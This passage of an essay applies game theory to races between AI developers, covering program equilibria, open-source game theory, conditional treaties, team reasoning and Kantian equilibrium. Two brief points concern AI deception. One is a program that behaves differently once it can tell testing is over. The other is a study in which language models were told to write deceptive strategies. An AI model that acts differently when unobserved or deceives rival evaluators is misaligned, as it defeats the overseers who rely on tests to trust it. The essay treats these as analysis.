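4. X therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

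The two programs can cooperate without being copies of each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. Real programs can't search forever, but Critch and colleagues show that the result holds for searches with a limit, if the limit is high enough.

The same logic can produce defection. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that seems more generous, since it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other. The proof uses the same four steps, with X as the statement that both defect.

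FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 60 points when it could safely have defected and got 66. LaVictoire and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits unconditional cooperators. This is an improvement for a selfish player, but in a race it would mean speeding up against the one rival that had held back without conditions.

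A more practical weakness is that FairBot cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will too, so it defects against a cooperative opponent whose code is too tangled to check. Searching through proofs is also very slow unless the program has guidance on where to look.

A program could also simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, so both always cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, presented in 2025, extends this approach to many more outcomes, but proves that simulating programs can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless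 they share a source of random numbers.

### How much must a rival see?

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked much of this theory by computer. They also studied a FairBot with limited search playing against the generous-looking program that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The two programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped, and Duclaux and colleagues proved that any two programs related in this way must make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

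Their work on partial transparency matters more for races. Suppose each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees of it. They prove that the program game then has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game, however much else the players reveal, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. A rival that can watch a program only during tests, for example, learns nothing about what the program will do when it can tell that the test is over.

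Between that case and full transparency, more information generally increased cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which the more successful programs spread. With full transparency, every population reached full cooperation. As they reduced what the programs could learn about each other, both the cooperation possible in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged declined, with a few small exceptions at low transparency. The results depend somewhat on which programs are in the pool. With ten programs instead of eight, 97.5 percent of populations reached full cooperation.

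Language models can now do some of the reading, without formal proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 percent with every name in the code scrambled. By the formula above, 88 percent accuracy would make Gauthier's disposition worthwhile once about a quarter of the population shared it. But the people who wrote those strategies weren't trying to fool anyone, and a rival in a race might be. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs to play against each other, those told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Much stronger models have appeared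 since, and they should be better at both reading code and deceiving.

### Conditional treaties

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the FairBot result as a proof of concept, since programs can be transparent to one another in a way that people can't. Critch and colleagues think institutions could come close to this transparency. They imagine two institutions that each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. The two inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, and sign a "cooperative affidavit" predicting that both will cooperate. Each institution's own policy makes it act on this prediction, so the prediction comes true even though the affidavit isn't a contract and carries no penalty.

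Some treaties have part of this structure. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it. If A and B had a treaty like that, ratifying would be safe. A would remain at 50 if B stayed out, and would get 60 if B joined and both complied. The condition removes the risk of being bound alone, but it also gives every named state a veto. The test ban was still not in force almost thirty years after it opened for signature.

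Once such a treaty is in force, each party can still gain 6 by cheating. The treaty resembles FairBot less closely here, because a government can change its policy after passing an inspection, while nobody can rewrite a submitted program after the other side has read it. Inspectors also see sites and records more easily than intentions. If a state can resume development somewhere inspectors don't look, it can change what it does without changing what its rival sees, and by the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues the treaty then adds nothing. The evaluators whom AI companies have promised to admit would make those companies more transparent. For an affidavit, the companies would also need internal rules that made them slow down once they knew that their rivals would.

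Most enforcement in real treaties works in more familiar ways. Sanctions make cheating less profitable, and a right to withdraw if the other side cheats is a version of the grim trigger. These may be the best tools available, but they work by changing the payoffs or adding later rounds, so their success doesn't show that cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma is rational.

To tell which kind of treaty it is, one can ask whether the parties would still comply if cheating carried no penalty and they would never deal with each other again. A state that would comply only for fear of the consequences is a straightforward maximiser facing new payoffs. A state would be closer to FairBot if its own law required it to hold back as long as inspectors certified that its rival was doing the same. The harder it was for the legislature to repeal that law, the closer the state would be.

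## Reasoning as a group: team reasoning and Kantian equilibrium

An actor deciding whether to race normally asks, "What should I do?", and both the dominance argument and the grim trigger start from that question. Some philosophers and economists think A and B should instead each ask, "What should we do?", and then do their own part of the answer. Their best evidence comes from a game that looks far easier than the prisoner's dilemma.

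### Hi-Lo

*What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes an example from *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006) by the economist Michael Bacharach. Two people each click on one of two letters without communicating. They get £100 each if both click on the first letter, £1 each if both click on the second, and nothing if they click on different letters. Game theorists call this kind of game Hi-Lo. Neither player can gain at the other's expense, and almost everyone sees at once that both should choose the first letter.

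Game theory cannot show that the players should choose high. High is the best response to high, but low is also the best response to low, so both matches are Nash equilibria. A player has a reason to choose high only if she expects her partner to, and he has a reason to choose it only if he expects her to, and so on without end. Both would rather have £100 than £1, but neither can choose both players' moves. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example, Rowena and Colin were stuck at the worse equilibrium of a Hi-Lo game.

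One argument for choosing high is that a player who knows nothing about her partner should treat his two choices as equally likely, which makes high worth £50 on average and low only 50p. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, object that this argument undermines its own assumption. If the reasoning is sound, an equally rational partner will follow it too and is certain to choose high, so his choices were never equally likely. A player who makes this mistake still gets her £100, but it would be odd if people could solve so simple a game only by reasoning badly.

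Altruism doesn't help either. Both players get the same payoff in every outcome, so a player who gives 60 percent weight to her own payoff and 40 percent to her partner's still values the outcomes at £100, £1 or nothing.

In practice, people usually choose high. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports an experiment in which 56 Dutch students played two versions of Hi-Lo. High paid ten times as much as low in one version and a ninth more in the other. In each version, 54 of the 56 chose high.

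### Regan's two buttons

Donald Regan, an American philosopher and lawyer, found the same gap in ethics. In an example from his *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the only two agents in the world, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. If both push, the world is worth 10. If neither does, it is worth 6, and if only one does, it is worth 0. Both agents follow act-utilitarianism, the theory that each person should do whatever has the best consequences.

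Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Each has done the best he can given what the other did, because pushing alone would have reduced the result from 6 to 0. Both have therefore obeyed act-utilitarianism. They would also have obeyed it if both had pushed, and the result would have been 10. Regan proved that the best joint result is always compatible with everyone's obeying act-utilitarianism, but obedience does not guarantee it.

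Regan thought it was obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push, but he denied that this follows from act-utilitarianism. Under that theory, not pushing is just as right for each of them if the other doesn't push.

Competitors with a shared aim could therefore stay stuck in a race. If S in the running example is lowered from 34 to 20, the average payoff is 60 when both actors cooperate, 50 when both defect and 43 when only one defects. Even if A and B both come to care only about this average, an actor who expects the other to defect should defect too, because that raises the average from 43 to 50.

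In Regan's remedy, which he called co-operative utilitarianism, each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. The agent then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, traces the problem to how act-utilitarianism has agents react to the world as they find it. That world includes other people who are also trying to work out what they ought to do, so what each person can achieve depends on what the others conclude.

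### Team reasoning, step by step

Sugden, Bacharach and others turned this idea into a theory of rational choice that does not require anyone to be a utilitarian. Gold and Sugden write it out as an argument that each member of a group can go through alone:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge among us that each member identifies with the group, meaning that each thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective.
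3. It is common knowledge among us that each member wants to achieve that objective as fully as possible.
4. It is common knowledge among us that one combination of actions achieves it better than any other.
5. So I should do my part in that combination.

In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both to choose high, so each player should choose high. This conclusion isn't conditional on what the other player does, so the regress never starts. In the running example, with the average payoff as the objective, the best combination is mutual cooperation, so A and B should both cooperate.

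Team reasoners can take different roles, whereas a superrational player expects others to match her choice because they think as she does. In another of Regan's examples, the world is worth 3 if both agents push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. Two agents who are certain to act alike can get at most 3 unless they randomise. If it were slightly better for Whiff to be the one who pushes, then as team reasoners Whiff would push and Poof would not. As the example stands, the two best combinations are tied, so step 4 fails and the argument doesn't determine which of them should push. Rivals in a race are seldom alike, so a theory that permits different roles suits them better. The best plan for two laboratories might be for the leader to wait while the other catches up.

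### When only some people reason this way

Steps 2 to 4 assume that everyone identifies with the group, which is a strong assumption to make about competitors. Bacharach thought that players of a prisoner's dilemma might see it either as a problem "for me" or as a problem "for us", much as people can see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit. A team reasoner must then allow for the possibility that the other player sees the game only as a problem "for me".

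Let ω be the probability that any given player is a team reasoner, and suppose that everyone else defects. With S at 20, a plan under which team reasoners cooperate gives the pair an average payoff of

60ω² + 43 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 50(1 − ω)².

If team reasoners defect as well, the average is 50. Subtracting 50 from the expression leaves ω(24ω − 14), which is positive when ω is above 7/12, or about 0.58. A team reasoner should cooperate above that level and defect below it. With S at its original 34, a lone cooperator doesn't lower the average, so team reasoners should cooperate however rare they are.

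The gains may go to the defectors, though. A team reasoner who cooperates gets 60 from another team reasoner and 20 from anyone else, so she expects 20 + 40ω, which exceeds 50 only if ω is above 0.75. If ω is two-thirds, she expects about 47, while a player who isn't a team reasoner expects about 61. The average has risen to 51, but the team reasoners are worse off. Someone who really identifies with the pair will accept this, but a government that answers to its own voters probably won't.

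### Do people reason as teams?

Colman, Pulford and Rose tested the theory on 81 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester. In the first of two experiments, participants chose among five ways of allocating money to themselves and an unseen partner, each with a story attached. When the story was about raising money for charity, 59 percent chose the option with the largest total (£5 for themselves and £6 for the partner), and 35 percent chose the one that paid them most (£6 and £4). When it was about a poker game, with slightly different sums, 22 percent chose the largest total and 59 percent chose the most for themselves.

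The stories clearly affected people's choices, but the experiment can't show that anyone reasoned as a team. *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, a published comment, explains that in these games team reasoners make the same choices as people who simply care about their partner. Whatever the partner did, the charity option added £11 to the pair's total and the selfish option added £10, so a kind person could choose the charity option without reasoning as part of a team.

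The second experiment used five abstract games with three choices each. Each game had one equilibrium and another outcome that paid both players more. The last column of the table gives the choice that pays best on average if the partner is equally likely to make any of the three.

| Game | Chose the best joint outcome | Chose the equilibrium | Chose the third option | Best against a random partner |
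|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 15% | 32% | Third option |
| 2 | 57% | 40% | 4% | Equilibrium |
| 3 | 56% | 5% | 40% | Joint outcome or third option |
| 4 | 86% | 7% | 6% | Joint outcome |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 0% | Equilibrium |

In every game, more than half the participants chose their part of the best joint outcome, although the lead over the equilibrium choice was statistically significant only in games 1, 3 and 4. More than three-quarters of these participants expected their partner to do the same, even though they would then have earned more by choosing something else.

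*Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* concludes that some participants were team reasoners and others fitted cognitive hierarchy theory. In that theory, people at the lowest level choose at random, and the rest assume that others think less deeply than they do. The last column supports this conclusion. In games 1, 2, 3 and 5, the second most popular choice does best, or ties for best, against a random partner. In game 4 the joint outcome does best against a random partner, which probably explains why 86 percent chose it. The 53 to 57 percent who did so in the other four games are a better guide to how many people might have been reasoning as a team.

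Even those figures may be too high. A person who wants a large total and expects a cooperative partner will also choose the joint outcome without thinking as a group, and so will an evidential reasoner, who takes her own choice as a sign of her partner's. In *Team reasoning and collective rationality* (2008), a reply to critics, Colman, Pulford and Rose accept that evidential reasoning could explain their results, but argue that it makes the wrong predictions in simple games where the best plan gives the two players different parts. This is a reasonable argument for team reasoning in general, but their own five games couldn't test it because they were all symmetric.

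### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer keeps the individual chooser but changes the comparison that the chooser makes. In a Nash equilibrium, no actor gains by changing only its own choice. In the equilibrium that Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, proposed, no actor would gain if everyone scaled their effort by the same factor. Write E₁ to Eₙ for the actors' efforts and Vᵢ for actor i's payoff. The efforts are a Kantian equilibrium if, for every actor,

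Vᵢ(rE₁, …, rEₙ) is largest when r = 1.

The name "Kantian equilibrium" refers to Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, stresses that his cooperators have ordinary preferences, with no added taste for fairness. Grillo (2026) likewise distinguishes this reasoning from altruism, because it supports a duty to do one's part rather than a wish to benefit others.

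Suppose all ten actors in the contest with shared hazard scale down their Nash equilibrium effort by the same factor. Everyone's chance of winning stays the same while the costs and the damage fall:

| Common factor | Effort by each | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | −39.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | −14.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 5.05 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 10 |

When everyone cuts effort by the same proportion, everyone benefits, even if some started out spending more than others. So no positive level of effort is a Kantian equilibrium. Zero effort, with the prize awarded by lot, is an equilibrium, but only trivially, because any multiple of zero is zero.

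Kantian racers don't always stop. Suppose the contestants' work is also useful, and that a total effort of X brings each of them a benefit of 6.6√X. In the Nash equilibrium they spend about 57 in total, and each ends about 3 behind. In the Kantian equilibrium they spend 9 in total, and each ends about 20 ahead. Nine is also the total that gives the group the largest joint payoff. Roemer (2018) gives a general theorem: if others' effort always helps an actor, or always harms it, every Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient. (The trivial case of zero effort is an exception. If nobody contributes to a public good, nobody can scale the contributions up.)

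The definition doesn't explain how everyone comes to think this way. If nine of the ten contestants make no effort, the tenth can take the whole prize with almost no effort. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, lists other problems, including how much players can lose when they fail to coordinate and how hard such equilibria can be to compute. He expects that extending the idea properly to all games will require something like Tennenholtz's programs that read each other's code.

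### The same share of what?

The rule "everyone should cut back by a tenth" is ambiguous unless it specifies what to cut. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, show that this choice affects the result. In their example, two countries pay to reduce pollution, and Country 1 can do so more cheaply. The countries could scale either the pollution each prevents or the money each spends.

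| | Payoff to country 1 | Payoff to country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Kantian, scaling pollution prevented | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Kantian, scaling money spent | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Unlike the Nash equilibrium, the Kantian equilibrium depends on how one describes the choices, and the countries disagree about which description to use. If they scale the pollution prevented, Country 2 gains almost nothing from cooperating. The economist Itai Sher raised the general problem in 2020. Roemer accepted it and replied that cooperation requires finding the relevant symmetry.

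Cooperation can also leave the weaker party worse off than no cooperation. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) considers two people with unequal wealth who pay for a public good. Each person's well-being rises with a score, which is the size of the fund multiplied by what that person has left. If they own 4 and 6, the richer one pays most of the cost in the Nash equilibrium, and both score about 11.1. If they cooperate by scaling their contributions together, each gives half of what they own, and the poorer one scores 10 and the richer one 15. The poorer person gains from this only if the other owns less than 1.25 times as much. If they instead scale what they keep, and keep equal amounts, both score 12.5, which for the richer one is worse than 15 but still better than 11.1. A transfer beforehand can also make cooperation worthwhile for both,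 at least when the inequality is just past the 1.25 limit.

*The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) extends this by showing that, under suitable rules, many different efficient outcomes can each be a Kantian equilibrium. The actors must then agree on which kind of cooperation to choose, which negotiators already know is hard. For example, AI companies could all cut computing power, research staff or the pace of releases by the same share, but a company with few chips and brilliant researchers would prefer a different option from one with many chips.

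### Known defectors

According to Regan, a cooperator whose rival is certain to race should take the rival's behaviour as given and do whatever is then best for everyone. In the running example with S at 20, that means defecting, since cooperating alone would lower the average from 50 to 43. If S were 40, cooperating alone would raise the average to 53, so a team reasoner would have to hold back and take 40 while the rival took 66, which many people would call being a sucker.

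Sugden's own version avoids this. His team reasoner is ready to do her part, but acts only if she has reason to believe that the others also identify with the group and reason the same way. Gold and Sugden compare endorsing this kind of reasoning to ratifying a treaty that takes effect only once enough states have joined. Since everyone is waiting for evidence about everyone else, they need a source of assurance, such as public commitments or a long history of cooperation, and racers usually have neither.

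Sloev and Lianos (2026) found in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* that Kantians can protect themselves in a similar way. In their model, two players contribute to a common good, and each has a dominant contribution, which is the amount it would contribute out of self-interest. Suppose each unit contributed is worth 1 to both players, and contributing x costs x²/2. Two self-interested players contribute 1 each and get 1.5 each, while two Kantians contribute 2 each and get 2 each. A Kantian who meets a self-interested player contributes about 1.62 and gets only 1.31, while the self-interested player gets 2.12, more than a Kantian gets when paired with another Kantian.

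Suppose instead that the Kantian scales only the part of each contribution above 1. The self-interested player contributes nothing above 1, so scaling doesn't change that player's contribution. The Kantian therefore cannot imagine the other contributing more, finds that contributing more on her own would not benefit her, and also contributes 1. Both get 1.5. Kantians now never do worse than self-interested players, and do better whenever they meet each other, provided they can recognise one another.

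In practice this Kantian cooperates with other Kantians and pursues her own interest with everyone else, much like Gauthier's constrained maximiser. The result also requires a dominant contribution as a baseline, which a contest for a prize lacks.

In a race, contestants who cooperate can leave themselves worse off if there are too few of them. If five of the ten contestants with the shared hazard became a team, they would stop, because a unit of effort would take 6 from their combined payoff, more than the improved odds would add. But the others would speed up, and at least six contestants have to stop together to gain by it.

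### A different way of reasoning, or different preferences?

Binmore makes the same objection here as he does to promise-keeping. If A cooperates because A cares about the pair, he argues, the theorist has given "a wrong analysis of the wrong game".

Gold and Sugden accept that payoffs measure what a player is trying to achieve, but they deny that the player has to be an individual. The table shows what A wants if A thinks of itself as a separate agent, in which case A should defect. If A thinks of itself as part of a pair, the relevant payoffs are the pair's, and A should cooperate. Both arguments are valid, but nobody can use both at once because they start from incompatible premises about who is acting.

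Hi-Lo provides most of the support for this reply, because no plausible change to the players' preferences makes high the only rational choice. If explaining the choice of high requires a new kind of reasoning, the same reasoning can explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with little added to the theory. But a player who cooperates with a cooperator knowingly gives up 6 points, whereas a player who chooses high gives up nothing if the other does too. Someone can therefore accept team reasoning as the solution to Hi-Lo and still ask why A should think of itself as part of a pair when that means giving up 6 points.

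Instrumental reasoning can't determine whether someone should reason as "I" or "we", since it needs an agent with an aim before it can start. Gold and Sugden admit that the argument between the two viewpoints seems to end in a stand-off. In Bacharach's theory, people don't choose how they see the game. Noticing that both could do better together makes "we" more likely to come to mind, while noticing the chance of a double-cross makes it less likely. This suggests that rivals who have spent years watching for double-crosses are less likely to think as "we".

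### Which group?

Even people willing to ask "What should we do?" must settle who "we" are. The head of an AI company might mean the company, its industry, its country or everyone alive. The theorists disagree about how to choose. Regan thought morality required each person to seek the good of all. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert held that people form a group by committing themselves to it. Bacharach saw identifying with a group as a psychological response that can't be judged right or wrong.

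*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proposes a test based only on behaviour, which counts a set of individuals as a collective agent if treating it as one helps to predict what it does. By that test, a price-fixing ring that holds together is a collective agent. The companies racing to build AI are not yet one, because someone who assumed they maximise their joint payoff would expect much more restraint than they show. The test identifies only groups that already exist, so a racer cannot use it to decide which group to join.

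Team reasoning can make a race worse when the team includes only one side. Suppose two countries of five people each compete for a prize worth 20 to every citizen of the winning country. Each country's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, and citizens choose how much of their own money to contribute. If each citizen thinks only of themselves, they contribute 1 each, because most of the benefit goes to their compatriots, and they can expect to end 9 ahead. If the citizens of each country reason as a team, they no longer free ride on each other and contribute 5 each. The odds are still even, so everyone can now expect to end only 5 ahead. Colman and colleagues observe that people set self-interest aside for the national, ethnic and religious groups with which they identify, "sometimes fervently", and those groups have fought most of history's arms races.

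A group that includes every racer can still harm people outside it. Suppose A and B are firms, cooperating means keeping prices high, and the running example gives their profits. Team reasoning favours the cartel, which brings them 60 each instead of 50. Kantian reasoning favours it too, since each firm would like all the firms to raise their prices. If the high prices cost customers 30 in total, the firms and customers together are 10 worse off.

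Regan's theory avoids this problem because it separates the people who cooperate from the people whose good they pursue. Even if the cooperators are only the two firms, they count the customers' 30 as well as their own 20, and so they compete. Parfit's demand that a moral theory work as a collective code supports the same conclusion, if the collective is everyone affected.

Regan's cooperators would judge a joint AI slowdown the same way, weighing what customers lose by waiting against any danger the slowdown spares people who have no say in the race. This test can also count against companies that agree to go fast. In the lowest-hazard region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that reasoned perfectly as a team would race, regardless of the risk to everyone else.
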